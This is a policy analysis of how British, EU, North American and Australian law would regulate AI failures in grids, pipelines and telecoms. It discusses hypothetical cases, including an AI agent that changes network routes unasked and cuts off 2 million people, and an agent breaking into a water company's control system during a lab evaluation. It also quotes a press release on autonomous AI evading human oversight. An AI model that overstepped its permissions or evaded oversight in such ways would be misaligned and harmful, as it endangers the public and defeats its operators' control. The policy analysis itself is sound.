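The British government has since made the most direct attempt so far to include AI in one of these laws. The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill had no separate AI clause when ministers introduced it in November 2025, and for most of the following year the pressure to add one came from outside the government. TheyWorkForYou's *Clause 15* (2026) records that on 5 February the Conservative shadow minister Ben Spencer moved an amendment on new machine-learning failures, using wording that PauseAI UK had proposed.

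In the Lords, Baroness Kidron's amendment would instead have inserted "an AI product or service" into the Bill's definition of a relevant digital service, alongside search engines. Some AI companies might then have had their own security duties, whether or not any utility used their products. It was a probing amendment, which peers use to get a minister to explain what a bill means. One version was meant to establish whether the definition included large language models and chatbots. Another version, published by UK Parliament and also signed by Lord Clement-Jones, was meant to establish whether it included generative AI models, including agents.

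On 12 October Narayan told the Commons in a written statement that the government was considering how to strengthen the regime so that "AI cyber and loss of control risks" were better understood and protected against. The accompanying press release, the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026), describes loss of control as a risk in which "autonomous AI systems evade human oversight". It also warns that an incident involving agents could develop faster and spread more widely than the major incidents that governments are set up to handle.

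The government tabled its new clause on 19 October, a week after the statement. The Lords agreed to it on 26 October and gave the Bill its third reading on 2 November. The Commons considered the Lords' amendments on 24 November.

The Bill was not yet law on 5 December because the two Houses had not agreed on every amendment. The government itself proposed the clause, so it is unlikely to delay the Bill, but nobody has any duties or powers under it yet. Royal Assent alone would not change that, because ministers still have to write the regulations the clause depends on.

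### What the clause would allow

The clause covers a compromise that may be due to "loss of oversight or control". The words "may be" should allow an official to start investigating on a reasonable suspicion. In the agent case, engineers needed two days to learn why the agent changed the routes. If an official had to prove the cause before asking for the logs, the company might have deleted them by then.

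"Oversight" and "control" are also alternatives. People lose control of an agent if it keeps changing the network after they have told it to stop. They can lose oversight much less noticeably, for example if nobody reads the agent's logs for a month. The press release's description fits loss of control better than loss of oversight. Ministers can include either or both when they define the terms in regulations.

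Narayan's statement is the best indication of what ministers want the regime to do. He spoke of reducing AI-driven risk across organisations and understanding AI incidents properly, as well as reporting near misses and sharing lessons. Air accident investigators similarly work out why one aircraft failed, partly so that airlines with the same model can act before theirs fail.

The regulations could give officials powers to enter and search premises, test AI systems and impose fines. The operator's regulator already has many of these powers under the NIS Regulations, including the power to test. The larger change would be applying such powers to AI companies. Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, an article for the news site UnHerd, says that ministers could inspect AI companies wherever they are, test their platforms and require developers to test their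 own models. In the agent case, an inspector could then request the old model and its settings from the developer, rather than relying on the telecoms company's contract to provide for them.

Before any of this can happen, the government has to consult and Parliament has to approve the regulations. Telecompaper reports that a second set of government changes to the Bill would restrict international information sharing to partners in the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the Five Eyes alliance (Australia, Canada, New Zealand, Britain and the United States). British officials who found a dangerous fault in a widely used agent could therefore pass the details to their counterparts in every jurisdiction compared here. Japan and South Korea are not on the list, so operators there might have to learn of the fault from public advisories or the developer.

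### Objections to the clause

Smith first objects that the power is too broad. She writes that if an energy company or data centre uses an AI model, the Bill could cover both the model and its developer as a critical supplier. She thinks this could happen even with an open-weight model, whose developer publishes the learned values so that anyone can download and run it.

That seems to go too far under the Bill as introduced, because a regulator can designate only direct suppliers. A developer that put a model online two years ago may never have heard of the company that downloaded it. But Smith has good reason to be uneasy about definitions that do not exist yet. An AI company reading the clause today can't tell whether it is covered, or what evidence to keep in case it is.

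Ministers' general defence is that the state needs to be able to find things out for itself. Narayan told Parliament that the government could not rely on AI companies alone to judge and control the dangers of their own products. The Medicare portal incident supports his argument, since OpenAI knew about the intrusion for 29 days before it told the agency. This is a good argument for an investigative power, but it doesn't settle how wide that power should be.

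Smith's complaint about scrutiny is stronger. The Lords agreed to the clause seven days after the government tabled it. According to UK Parliament, the Lords committees on the constitution and on delegated powers published their reports on the Bill in July, before the AI clause was tabled. The delegated powers committee exists to question powers like this one, which leaves its main definitions to regulations. Smith expected 26 October to be the only real opportunity for debate. The Commons had its own stage on 24 November, but MPs usually deal with a whole set of Lords amendments in a few hours.

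The regulations will come back to Parliament, which can approve or reject them but normally can't amend them. The Commons hardly ever rejects regulations, and the usual example dates from 1979. The government's answer is consultation, and the Cabinet Office promised to work out the details with parliamentarians, technical experts and the operators who would have to carry them out. Operators can improve a draft, but they have little reason to argue for limits on powers over other companies.

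There is a reasonable case for leaving some definitions until later, because a definition of "AI agent" written in November 2025 might already look odd, and amending an Act takes much longer than amending regulations. But Parliament could have left ministers to define an agent and still settled who may enter a building and on what grounds. The trigger for an investigation partly settles the grounds, because there must be a compromise to investigate. How much this protects a company depends on how serious the compromise has to be.

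The dispute over foreign developers is partly about access. Smith argues that Britain has no general-purpose AI developer, so it depends on American and Chinese models, including for finding flaws in its own software. She cites research by the Centre for the Governance of AI that found developers had delayed or withheld 7% of model releases in Britain compared with the United States, and 11% in the EU. On these figures, if British rules became as heavy as the EU's, perhaps another 4 releases in 100 would be delayed or withheld.

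That harm matters, but the 7% built up before the clause existed, so the figures don't show that the clause would cause it. A power to investigate after a failure also gives developers less reason to delay a release than a rule requiring prior approval, although a power to order tests could come closer to such a rule if ministers used it routinely. Foreign laboratories already let the AI Security Institute test some models before release. Narayan said the institute was evaluating the latest generation, including Gemini 4 Argon, and that ministers had been working with the laboratories and the US government to keep that access. A company can withdraw from such an arrangement at any time, and a government would then be better placed if it could compel an inspection afterwards.

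The power would be difficult to use abroad, because a British inspector can't search an office in San Francisco without American help. Officials would have more influence over developers that have British offices or want to keep British customers. The power would be least effective against a small foreign supplier that has no British office and doesn't mind losing its British customers, and the maker of a pipeline's leak detector could easily be such a supplier.

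Other critics would say the clause covers too little. The UK government says the NIS Regulations "do not cover the whole economy". The Bill leaves out the food sector, for instance, and Narayan wrote to MPs in July to explain why. If an AI agent cancelled a supermarket chain's deliveries for a week, the consequences could be worse than those of many power cuts, but the supermarket would not be an operator of an essential service. Kidron's amendment would have partly addressed this by starting from the AI product rather than the customer.

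Smith and Kidron could both be right. The clause may give officials wide powers over an AI company once one of its products is involved in a compromise at a water company, but none if the compromise is at a grocer. Any regime built around essential services will produce such differences. That seems tolerable if the aim is to protect those services, but a minister who presents the clause as Britain's answer to AI agents in general would be promising too much.

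### Which test cases it would reach

This clause may not cover the agent case, although the case seems an obvious fit because an AI system acted by itself, in a way nobody had asked for, and cut off 2 million people. The operator is a telecoms company, and the Bill excludes public telecoms networks from its essential services. Unless the regulations reach the company or its supplier in some other way, Ofcom would have to investigate under the Telecommunications Security Act. That Act already lets Ofcom order tests and interview staff, though mainly at the operator and not at the developer.

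If the same agent had been switching circuits for an electricity distributor, the clause would fit much better. The distributor might still argue that it never lost control, because the agent stayed within its permissions and engineers reversed the change the same day. The investigator could then rely on the word "oversight", since no one was watching when the agent acted. If the agent had followed a planted instruction, loss of control would be easier to argue, because an attacker had taken over some of the control. The investigator would not need to know at the start whether an instruction had been planted.

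The leak case probably doesn't count as loss of control. The pipeline company lost control of which version of the detector it was running, but it lost it to people at the supplier, who installed an update in the ordinary way, and the detector did not evade anyone. Unless ministers define loss of control to include changes that a supplier makes without the operator's agreement, the regulator would have only its existing inspection powers.

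The forecast case fits the clause even less well. Staff could have ignored the model on any morning, and it could only produce a number. A regulator might say that the company lost oversight when people stopped comparing forecasts with demand. That is a fair reading of the ordinary English, but ministers have talked throughout about autonomous agents, and a court would probably hesitate to apply the clause to a forecasting tool. The inspector would have to rely on the general security duty, which already lets her ask for the four columns of data.

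The clause might be most useful in a British case like that of the Medicare portal. Suppose an AI agent broke into a British water company's control system during a foreign laboratory's internal evaluation. The water company could show inspectors what had happened on its own computers, but only the laboratory would have the agent's instructions and the record of what it did. If the laboratory supplied nothing to the water company, the critical supplier route that worries Smith would not apply. Whether British officials could demand the laboratory's records would depend on regulations that ministers have not yet drafted.

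## What AI statutes and safety law add

Most of the powers described so far come from cybersecurity law, and several are weakest when there has been no attack. Governments can also regulate the same companies through AI statutes and through safety and reliability law. An AI statute regulates the AI system, starting with its developer. Safety and reliability law covers whether a company ran its grid, pipeline or network properly, whatever caused the failure. Of the five jurisdictions, only the EU has a general AI statute that covers infrastructure, but all five have safety or reliability rules for at least some infrastructure.

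### Safety components under the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act of 2024 puts its heaviest duties on "high-risk" systems. Annex III lists these by area, and point 2 covers AI meant to serve as a safety component in running critical digital infrastructure, road traffic systems, or water, gas, heating and electricity supplies. Critical digital infrastructure includes public telecoms networks, data centres and cloud services. Oil is not on the list, so point 2 doesn't cover the oil pipeline in the leak case, though it could cover a gas pipeline with the same detector.

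The Act's recitals, which explain its purpose, describe a safety component of infrastructure as one that directly protects the infrastructure, or people and property, but is "not necessary in order for the system to function" (Mishcon de Reya, *Recital 55*). A fire alarm in a data centre is the usual example, because the servers can run without it. Oddly, an AI system that runs a network minute by minute fits this description less well than an alarm that only monitors the network, because the network cannot function without the AI system.

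The EU has since changed the legal definition. Under *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), in force since 27 July, a component qualifies if its intended purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to the health and safety of people or property, or if its failure would endanger them. The developer determines the intended purpose. The Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) gives text that excludes AI used solely for non-safety aspects of functions such as performance optimisation and automation, but still covers any system whose failure would endanger health and safety.

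The European Commission published its *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) on 19 May, seven weeks before the EU adopted the new definition. According to *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight*, a briefing by the law firm McCann FitzGerald, the draft adds a condition that the operator must be a "critical entity" that its government has designated under the Critical Entities Resilience Directive. The same leak detector could therefore be high-risk at one gas company and not at another. Operators don't have to tell a developer that they are designated, though they can demand high-risk compliance in their purchasing documents.

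Point 2 excludes AI used solely for cybersecurity. The European Commission's *Critical Infrastructure* page gives the example of a tool that monitors a grid company's network traffic for intruders and alerts security staff. The exclusion makes sense for a tool that only sends alerts. A tool that can disconnect controllers is more worrying, because it could stop a pump if it wrongly classifies a controller as infected. Its developer would still call it a cybersecurity product, but a regulator could reply that its failure endangers people.

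### How the Commission treats advisory tools

Forecasting is the easiest case to classify. The European Commission says that AI forecasting energy demand is not high-risk where other systems handle the core safety functions. It says the same of a tool that predicts grid imbalances, for example over 15-minute intervals. The Commission accepts that bad predictions from such a tool could affect grid stability and then the electricity supply, but it considers the link between the tool and that harm too indirect to make the tool high-risk.

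Its examples are less consistent about tools that look for anomalies in grid data. A tool that supports decisions about load distribution, grid stability or shutdowns is high-risk, but one whose findings a human operator checks is not, because it only enriches the operator's decisions. Both tools advise a person, and Addleshaw Goddard, another law firm, notes that under the same guidelines human involvement does not by itself take a system out of the high-risk category. A developer could probably describe the same product either way, although a disclaimer won't keep it out of that category if its marketing encourages high-risk uses.

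The draft's examples do not include leak detection. A leak detector on a gas pipeline seems to fit one of the draft's six safety functions, monitoring for situations that may directly lead to physical harm, and the Commission counts an AI pressure sensor in a water system as high-risk. However, the Commission excludes patrol robots in heating plants because they can detect a problem but not intervene, which is also true of a leak detector that only raises an alarm. It also excludes predictive maintenance of gas pipelines where separate safety systems keep working. If the detector is the pipeline's only alarm, no such system backs it up, so high-risk seems the better classification.

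The draft puts network optimisation outside the category, which would exclude the telecoms agent, but the new definition makes this less certain. About 340 million Americans make about 240 million emergency calls a year. At that rate, 2 million subscribers would try to make roughly 640 emergency calls in four hours. It is hard to argue that an agent able to block those calls poses no danger to health. The final guidelines should address this, but they won't bind anyone, and only the Court of Justice can settle what the Act means.

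In the European Commission's *Report adopted pursuant to Article 112(1) of Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2026), several respondents, including companies and campaign groups, propose widening point 2 to cover systems integral to the reliability and continuity of infrastructure, which would include demand forecasting systems. For now, the Commission has decided only to monitor how widely operators use such systems and what harm results.

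That evidence may be slow to arrive. The Commission's main source on past harm was a database of 3,791 incidents, drawn mostly from media reports, and reporters covering a power cut may never learn that a forecasting model had drifted. A new entry must also pose at least as much risk to health, safety or fundamental rights as the existing ones, so supporters would have to show that power cuts hurt people rather than just inconvenience them.

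### What the Act requires, and when

The table gives the main duties for a high-risk system. The Act calls the developer a "provider".

| Subject | Developer | Operator |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | State the expected accuracy and monitor performance after sale | Monitor the system as the instructions describe |
| Human oversight | Build in a way to override or stop the system | Assign trained people with authority to do so |
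| Logs | Make the system record events automatically | Keep the logs it controls for at least six months |
| Faults | Correct, disable or withdraw the system and tell operators | Stop using the system if it presents a risk, and tell the developer |
| Serious incidents | Report to the national authority | Tell the developer, then the authority |
| Major changes | Assess the system again | Take on the developer's duties if it makes the change itself |

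These duties would fill several gaps in cybersecurity law. The developer's duty to tell operators about faults would come close to filling the gap in the reporting rules, and monitoring after sale would address model drift. But none of these duties apply to the forecasting model, because it isn't high-risk.

The Act also reaches further up the supply chain than the British Bill's power over direct suppliers. If a specialist firm builds a high-risk network assistant on a large laboratory's model, the two companies must agree in writing what information and technical access the laboratory will provide. The version published by the Future of Life Institute exempts most free and open-source components from this duty, but not general-purpose models.

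A laboratory can avoid legal duties more easily when the operator creates the risk. An operator that turns a general assistant into a high-risk system takes over the laboratory's legal duties. The laboratory must then help, for instance by disclosing known limitations and failure modes, unless it has clearly prohibited customers from putting its product to high-risk use, as many laboratories presumably will.

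None of the high-risk duties applies yet. They were due to take effect on 2 August 2026, but technical standards and national authorities were not ready, so the European Union moved the date to 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as lifts.

Systems already on the market by December 2027 are exempt unless their design changes significantly. The exemption applies to the type and model, not to each unit sold. A gas company could therefore buy a leak detector in 2030 that is exempt because the developer sold the first one in November 2027 and has not changed the design. Systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case.

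This exemption suits machinery better than learned models. A model can drift for years without anyone changing its design, so drift alone would never end the exemption, though an overnight update might. Lowering a detector's sensitivity can mean changing one number, which hardly seems significant, but it determines which leaks the company is alerted to.

### Where the Act and NIS2 overlap

On the Commission's reading, every operator that point 2 covers is also under NIS2, because NIS2 applies to all critical entities whatever their size. But most NIS2 companies will have no duties under point 2. Where both laws apply, the operator has to control access, keep records and report failures under each, while the developer's duties come mainly from the AI Act.

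The clearest overlap is in reporting. The Act defines serious incidents to include a death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, and a "serious and irreversible disruption" of critical infrastructure. Draft guidance from the European Commission (2025) treats a disruption as irreversible if, for example, the company has to rebuild physical infrastructure or permanently loses essential data. Power returned after two hours in the forecast case, and phone service returned after four hours in the agent case, so neither outage would qualify by itself. A death caused by a failed emergency call would qualify if the agent were high-risk.

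According to Latham & Watkins, a developer must report a serious incident within 15 days of learning of it, within 10 days if it may have caused a death, and within two days if it irreversibly disrupted infrastructure. The operator must tell the developer "immediately", which the draft interprets as within 24 hours, according to Taylor Wessing (2025). These notices could help a developer notice the same fault at several customers.

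To avoid duplicate reports, *Article 73* of the Act requires a developer that is itself subject to equivalent EU reporting duties to report only breaches of fundamental rights. Both law firms describe the draft guidance as applying this limit to whole sectors, including those under NIS2. Whether the limit depends on the developer or the sector could matter a great deal if the leak case involved gas.

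Suppose the detector's maker has 30 employees and isn't subject to NIS2. If the exception depends on the developer's own duties, the maker must report the environmental damage under the AI Act. If the exception covers the whole sector, only the NIS2 reporting duty applies, and it falls on the pipeline company. But it is unclear whether a detector that stayed on has lost its "integrity" under NIS2, so the pipeline company might decide it had no incident to report. The authorities could then receive no report from either company, although both laws were meant to cover the leak.

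The gap is wider for advisory tools. The AI Act doesn't cover most forecasts, and NIS2 covers the systems that produce them but doesn't clearly require anyone to check the forecasts' accuracy. Neither law requires reports of near misses.

### Canada's lapsed AI bill

Canada's proposed AI statute, the Artificial Intelligence and Data Act, was part of Bill C-27, which the government introduced in June 2022. Critics complained that the act left too much to later regulations and that ministers had consulted too few people before introducing it. Bill C-27 was still in committee when it lapsed in January 2025, along with the first cybersecurity bill. The government revived only the cybersecurity bill.

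The bill might not have done much for infrastructure even if it had passed. It would have regulated "high-impact" systems, and in late 2023 the industry minister proposed seven classes of these. They included hiring, health care and policing but not critical infrastructure, so the cabinet would have had to add AI used in grids or pipelines later.

Britain and Australia have no general AI statute, and the United States has none at the federal level. A narrow 2025 Montana law requires a company that lets AI control a critical infrastructure facility to write a risk management policy. For most operators outside the EU, the realistic alternative to cybersecurity law is the safety and reliability law they already follow.

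### Grid reliability and the forecast case

American reliability law has dealt with silent software failures before. On 14 August 2003, alarm software failed in the control room of FirstEnergy, an Ohio utility, and staff didn't realise they were no longer receiving warnings. Power lines went out of service one after another, and about 50 million people in the United States and Canada lost electricity. No attacker was involved. Two years later, Congress gave the federal regulator authority to make reliability standards mandatory.

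NERC's operating standards therefore apply to the forecast case whether or not anyone acted maliciously. BAL-001 allows a company's imbalance between supply and demand to stay outside a set limit for no more than 30 minutes at a time. If reserves are too small, staff may have to disconnect customers to restore the balance, and another standard requires a plan for doing so. The company in the forecast case could cut off 60,000 customers and still comply with both standards. They protect the whole grid from collapse, which is more important than any one neighbourhood's supply. But complying with them doesn't prove that the forecast was good.

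The requirement for a next-day plan comes closer, but it doesn't make the company measure its forecast errors. TOP-010 is a more promising model. It requires transmission operators to set criteria for the quality of the analysis behind their real-time assessments, show that quality to control-room staff, and act when it is poor. They must also have a monitor that warns them if their alarm software fails, a warning FirstEnergy's staff didn't have.

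TOP-010 covers real-time analysis, not next-day demand forecasts. NERC could extend the same steps to forecasts without defining AI. The criterion could be the average error over a week, which would have exposed the drift by about week 14. The required action could be to schedule extra reserves until someone fixed the model. These rules would work equally well for a forecast from a spreadsheet. Several Canadian provinces that apply NERC's standards could adopt the change too.

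### Pipeline control rooms and the leak case

The Pipeline and Hazardous Materials Safety Administration (PHMSA), part of the US Department of Transportation, regulates pipeline safety separately from TSA's security directives. Its rules require oil pipelines to have an effective way to detect leaks. Companies that use software to detect leaks must run, maintain and test it according to an industry standard, API RP 1130. The rules don't distinguish between faults by who caused them.

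PHMSA's control-room rules add some useful checks. At least once a year, an oil pipeline company must verify that its safety-related alarms have the correct settings. Every month it must look for suppressed alarms and false alarms. Every year it must test its plan for running the pipeline by hand. It must also coordinate changes that could affect the control room with the staff who work there.

A 1999 pipeline accident in Bellingham, Washington, shows why that last duty matters. The pipeline ruptured and released about 237,000 gallons of petrol, which caught fire and killed three people. Federal investigators found that staff had been doing database work on the live control computer, which stopped responding when controllers needed it. Like the detector's update, the work was a routine change made without enough thought for the people relying on the system.

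In the leak case, a PHMSA inspector could ask why the company let a supplier change a safety alarm overnight without the control room knowing. The inspector wouldn't need to show that the update was unauthorised or that the detector had lost its integrity. PHMSA's oversight fits this case much better than TSA's directives, which would apply only while the company suspected a cyber incident.

The existing checks could still miss the fault. The annual check of alarm settings may come eleven months after the update, and it may cover only the threshold on the screen, not the learned values inside the model. A less sensitive detector also produces fewer false alarms, so the first monthly review after the update could make the fault look like an improvement. PHMSA could address this by requiring companies to rerun recorded or simulated leaks after every update.

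A comparable Canadian rule requires pipelines overseen by the federal energy regulator to have a control system that records alarms and detects leaks. On oil pipelines, the leak detection must meet a national standard. Unlike the new cybersecurity Act, this rule is already in force. The same regulator will supervise pipelines under both, so it could start asking operators about AI in leak detection now and use the answers when the Act takes effect.

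### Emergency calls and the agent case

The outage rules already require the telecoms operator to report the agent's mistake, and rules on emergency calls can require more. American telecoms companies must notify emergency call centres within 30 minutes of discovering an outage that could affect those centres, while notice to the FCC is due within two hours. Providers of the emergency call network must also take reasonable steps to keep it reliable, and certify each year what they have done about backup power, duplicate circuits and monitoring.

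None of those steps limits which routes an AI agent can change. An American company could certify that it had backup power at every site and still give an agent credentials that could disconnect 2 million people. In Britain, Ofcom's broader rule requires phone companies to take all necessary measures to ensure uninterrupted access to emergency services, and a regulator could reasonably treat a limit on the agent's permissions as one such measure.

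Emergency-call rules can also require a fallback that the agent can't switch off. After the Rogers outage, Canada's main telecoms companies agreed to carry one another's emergency calls during major failures. Such an agreement protects callers whether an engineer, an AI agent or a hacker caused the failure. It doesn't help a shop that can't take card payments, but it addresses the most dangerous part of the agent case, the loss of emergency calls.

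Safety rules can sometimes also reach a software supplier. In April 2014, a counter in call-routing software run by a contractor, Intrado, reached a preset limit, and the software stopped routing calls. More than 6,600 emergency calls in seven states failed over six hours. The FCC could investigate Intrado as well as the phone companies because the FCC's rules covered firms that provide emergency call services, not only those that own networks. A telecoms regulator could use the same approach for a supplier that runs an AI agent for an operator.

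### Choosing a route

Safety law's main advantage is that it is already in force and its inspectors understand the service. A pipeline inspector knows how quickly an operator should notice a 2% leak, even if she has never trained a model. Under the AI Act, national authorities will supervise point 2 systems, including products whose developer also built the underlying model. In May 2026 the European Commission reported that countries were still designating authorities under the Act, and a new authority may know a lot about AI but nothing about pipeline equipment such as compressors.

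Safety law changes slowly, though. Congress ordered PHMSA to write control-room rules in December 2006, and the agency finished them three years later. AI products change much faster. Regulators can save time by explaining how an existing rule applies to a learned model, if the rule is broad enough. They can also ask questions under a general duty to provide safe and reliable service, as New York did with its AI inventory.

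The best argument for an AI statute is that it can regulate developers. PHMSA can make pipeline companies test their detectors, one company at a time, but the developer that shipped the bad update has no obligations to PHMSA. Under the AI Act, the maker of a high-risk detector would have to correct it and warn every operator using it. An AI authority could also see that a gas company and a water company had bought the same model. Their safety regulators might miss this because each is responsible for one industry and they might never share the information.

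More laws won't automatically make operators safer. A European gas company that uses a leak detector classed as high-risk AI could answer to a pipeline safety inspector, a cybersecurity authority and an AI authority for the same leak, and their demands may conflict. Suppose the safety inspector orders a lower alarm threshold than the developer's instructions allow. If the developer's original assessment didn't cover this change, it might count as a major modification and make the company responsible for the detector as if it had built it. The company would then have a reason to resist a sensible order.

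A better arrangement would let the safety regulator decide how well the service must perform and lead the investigation when it fails. The AI authority would make developers supply test results and warn their customers, and the cybersecurity authority would handle access, tampering and attacks. The operator should be able to send one report to all three. The safety regulator is the natural lead because a leak matters just as much whether the operator uses AI or conventional software.

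Such an arrangement would still have power over developers only where the AI Act's narrow definition applies, so it would not reach a forecasting company. Widening point 2 to cover every tool that affects reliability would fix that, but it would also bring in thousands of low-stakes products. A narrower addition would cover advisory systems that an operator relies on for decisions that could cut off many customers. The operator knows better than the developer whether staff rely on a model, so it would have to tell the developer when they were using its forecast for such decisions.

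## What the enforcement records show

Operators have more reason to take a duty to monitor AI seriously if regulators have enforced similar duties before. Most of the laws compared here allow large fines, but regulators have announced few fines, and none of the published cases appears to concern an operator's AI model. The best available evidence is therefore how regulators have treated faulty software, missing backup plans and mistakes by suppliers.

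### What the laws allow and what regulators publish

The table is current as of early December 2026. "None known" means that no regulator appears to have announced a fine, though one may have imposed a fine without announcing it.

| Regime | In force since | Maximum penalty for a company | Published reports and checks | Public fines | Missing from the public record |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NERC CIP | 2008 | More than $1.5 million per violation per day | One incident report and more than 800 violations of five standards in 2025 | Several, the largest $10 million in 2019 | Individual penalties since 2020 |
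| UK, NIS Regulations | 2018 | £17 million | 47 incident reports in 2019–2021; improvement plans at 61 operators by 2022 | None known | Inspection results and a full count of notices |
| UK, telecoms security | 2022 | 10% of turnover | Summaries of investigations | £17.5 million in 2024 | Most inspection findings |
| EU, NIS2 | October 2024 or later, depending on the country | A ceiling of at least €10 million or 2% of worldwide turnover for essential entities | Commission action against late member states | None known against a grid, pipeline or telecoms company | A comparable count for all 27 countries |
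| US, TSA pipeline directives | 2021 | Roughly $15,000 per violation per day | Action plans and warning notices, without a full count | None known | Companies' names, incident totals and unresolved breaches |
| Australia, Security of Critical Infrastructure Act | 2018; risk programmes since 2023 | Usually under A$2 million per breach | Little about individual operators | None known, and no known court action | Which operators officials have checked, and with what result |
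| Canada, Critical Cyber Systems Protection Act | Not in force | C$15 million per violation | None | None | There is no record yet |

The maximum daily penalty for American grid companies is about a hundred times that for American pipeline companies. A pipeline company that breached one TSA requirement every day for a year would in theory face about $5.5 million in penalties, an amount a grid company could reach in four days. Britain's maximum may rise soon. The Bill as introduced would allow fines of up to £17 million or 4% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, for the more serious breaches. For a company with a turnover of £5 billion, the maximum would rise from £17 million to £200 million.

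Few regulators go anywhere near these limits, so the maximum is a poor guide to what an operator should expect.

### Many violations and few incidents on the American grid

NERC has the fullest record, mainly because grid companies report their own violations. Five CIP standards accounted for more than 800 violations in 2025, according to RTO Insider's *NERC Says Violation Backlog Dropped in 2025* (2026). Among the standards on planning and operating the grid, the one with the most reported violations, which covers maintenance of protection equipment, had only 89. The backlog of unresolved violations fell by nearly half during the year.

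Over the same twelve months, NERC received one report of a qualifying cyber incident, the fewest on record, according to a second RTO Insider article, *NERC* (2026). Miller, in *Four Years In*, counted three attempted compromises the year before, in 2024. He explains that the federal regulator widened the reporting rule in 2018 because companies had been reporting only compromises that disrupted the grid. The wider rule has still produced only a handful of reports.

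The violation and incident counts measure different things. A company violates a CIP standard if its staff assess a security patch on day 40 when the limit is day 35, even if no harm results. An incident requires a malicious act or a suspicious event. A forecast that gradually became less accurate would probably appear in neither count.

Trends in violation numbers are also hard to interpret. WECC's *Oversight Trends Update* (2026), from the body that monitors the western grid, shows that companies there self-reported 50% more CIP violations than four years earlier, with notable increases in patch management and physical security. WECC's explanations include stronger internal controls, new versions of the standards, and one compliance problem that affects several related companies, so the increase doesn't necessarily mean that companies have become careless. Stronger controls can raise the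 count because a company that starts checking its patch records properly will find older violations.

NERC and its regional bodies close most minor cases without a penalty if the company fixes the problem. The largest CIP penalty to become public was a $10 million settlement in January 2019 for 127 violations, an average of about $79,000 each. Even at $1 million per violation, the penalty for a single day could have been $127 million. NERC rated 13 of the violations as serious, and it attributed many violations to managers who were not involved enough and business units that worked in isolation. It withheld the company's name, but press reports identified it as Duke Energy.

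A smaller case is closer to the problem of AI suppliers. In 2018 a company later identified as Pacific Gas and Electric agreed to pay $2.7 million after a contractor copied data about the company's systems to its own network, where more than 30,000 records were accessible online for 70 days. The operator paid for its supplier's mistake, as the pipeline company would in the leak case. But NERC was enforcing a specific requirement to protect information, and it has no equivalent requirement on whether a supplier's update makes a product worse.

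Since September 2020, NERC and the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission have kept filings about individual CIP penalties entirely confidential to avoid helping attackers. The public would not know if one of those cases involved a machine-learning model. The commission's audits are confidential too. *FERC Staff Audit Report Identifies CIP Standard Compliance Risks in FY2025*, a summary by the law firm Troutman Pepper Locke, reports that most of the audited companies' processes met the standards, but that some potential violations and security risks remained. The commission's staff do publish general lessons from the audits, which would be a sensible way to warn operators about a recurring AI fault.

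### Regulators that prefer persuasion

British regulators have had the NIS Regulations for more than eight years. They can issue increasingly severe notices, which the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the regulator for digital services, lists as information, enforcement and penalty notices. They appear to have relied mostly on advice and agreed plans. According to the UK Government's *Second Post Implementation Review of the Network and Information Systems Regulations 2018*, which ministers signed off in March 2022, 61 operators, or 14% of those designated, had confirmed improvement plans to reduce their vulnerabilities.

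The same review concluded that the responsible department needed to find out why regulators were not using their enforcement powers "where it is merited". This rules out one explanation for the lack of fines, that no operator had done anything to deserve one. Regulators also told the reviewers that they needed more resources to enforce the rules effectively.

Operators reported only 13 incidents in 2019, 12 in 2020 and 22 in 2021, according to the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. With about 436 operators, that is roughly one report per operator every 28 years. The department also says that several high-profile incidents appeared in the press although the companies had not given regulators crucial details that the Regulations required. The National Cyber Security Centre also heard informally about many more incidents than the regulators did. According to the review, some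 operators may not have reported incidents because they feared a fine, although reporting an incident is not itself a ground for one.

The UK Government review warns that the incidents reported in 2019 and 2020 were not necessarily cyber incidents. If some were ordinary equipment failures, operators and regulators may already be applying the reporting duty more broadly than the strict wording about "security" requires, which is more encouraging for using the law to govern AI.

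The duty also seems to have changed what companies do. Of the 68 operators of essential services that answered the survey, 79% said they had introduced or strengthened policies because of the Regulations, and 71% reported more board support for cybersecurity. Companies that volunteer for a government survey are probably more diligent than average, and the overall response rate was only 14%. Even so, a broad duty can have some effect without fines, at least on companies that want to comply. In the same survey, 42% of those who answered a question about staffing said they lacked the skills and capacity to meet their obligations, and a duty to test AI models would add to the same staff's work.

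Pinsent Masons noted after the 2022 review that several regulators had issued fuller guidance, which partly answered criticism of their early years. The next review is due in 2027.

TSA's record is worse in that the agency had trouble compiling it. According to HSToday, a September 2023 audit by the Department of Homeland Security's inspector general found that several critical pipeline operators had missed requirements in the detailed directive of July 2021. TSA had issued warning notices and agreed action plans with operators, but it had no formal system for tracking compliance and could not easily say which requirements remained unresolved. It also had not followed up on companies' own assessments of whether their security measures worked.

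GAO, Congress's auditor, found in November 2024 that TSA and its parent department had implemented one of six cybersecurity recommendations, partly addressed another and not implemented the other four. Earlier that year, GAO had found that the directives did not align with leading practices against ransomware, even though they were issued after a ransomware attack. In 2018, TSA officials told GAO that thin staffing prevented them from conducting more pipeline security reviews.

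If TSA could not track whether companies had met a fixed list of security measures, it would struggle to track whether they kept promises to retest AI models after every update. A basic register of what each company must do and whether an inspector has checked it would help AI supervision more than a higher maximum fine.

Australia has given operators several years to adjust, and its Department of Home Affairs doesn't appear to have taken any of them to court under the Act. Boards must approve an annual report on the company's risk programme and send it to the government. Outsiders can't check those reports against the systems themselves, and they can't even find out who operates the systems of national significance. The Australian Signals Directorate responded to more than 1,200 cyber incidents in the year to June 2025, about 13% of them in critical infrastructure. But that total includes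 voluntary reports, so it doesn't measure how well operators comply with the reporting duty.

### Laws that are too new to judge

Most formal action under NIS2 has been against governments. In May 2025, the European Commission sent reasoned opinions to 19 of the 23 member states that were late in adopting national laws to implement it. A reasoned opinion is the last formal step before the Commission can take a country to the Court of Justice. Germany's implementing law took effect only in December 2025. Authorities that have just finished registering companies are unlikely to begin enforcement with fines.

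The first NIS Directive doesn't offer much guidance either. The European Union records in the recitals of NIS2 that member states differed widely in how they supervised and enforced the old rules, which was one reason for replacing them. NIS2 narrows the differences by setting a minimum for each country's highest fine, but a country can set a €10 million maximum and still never impose a fine that large.

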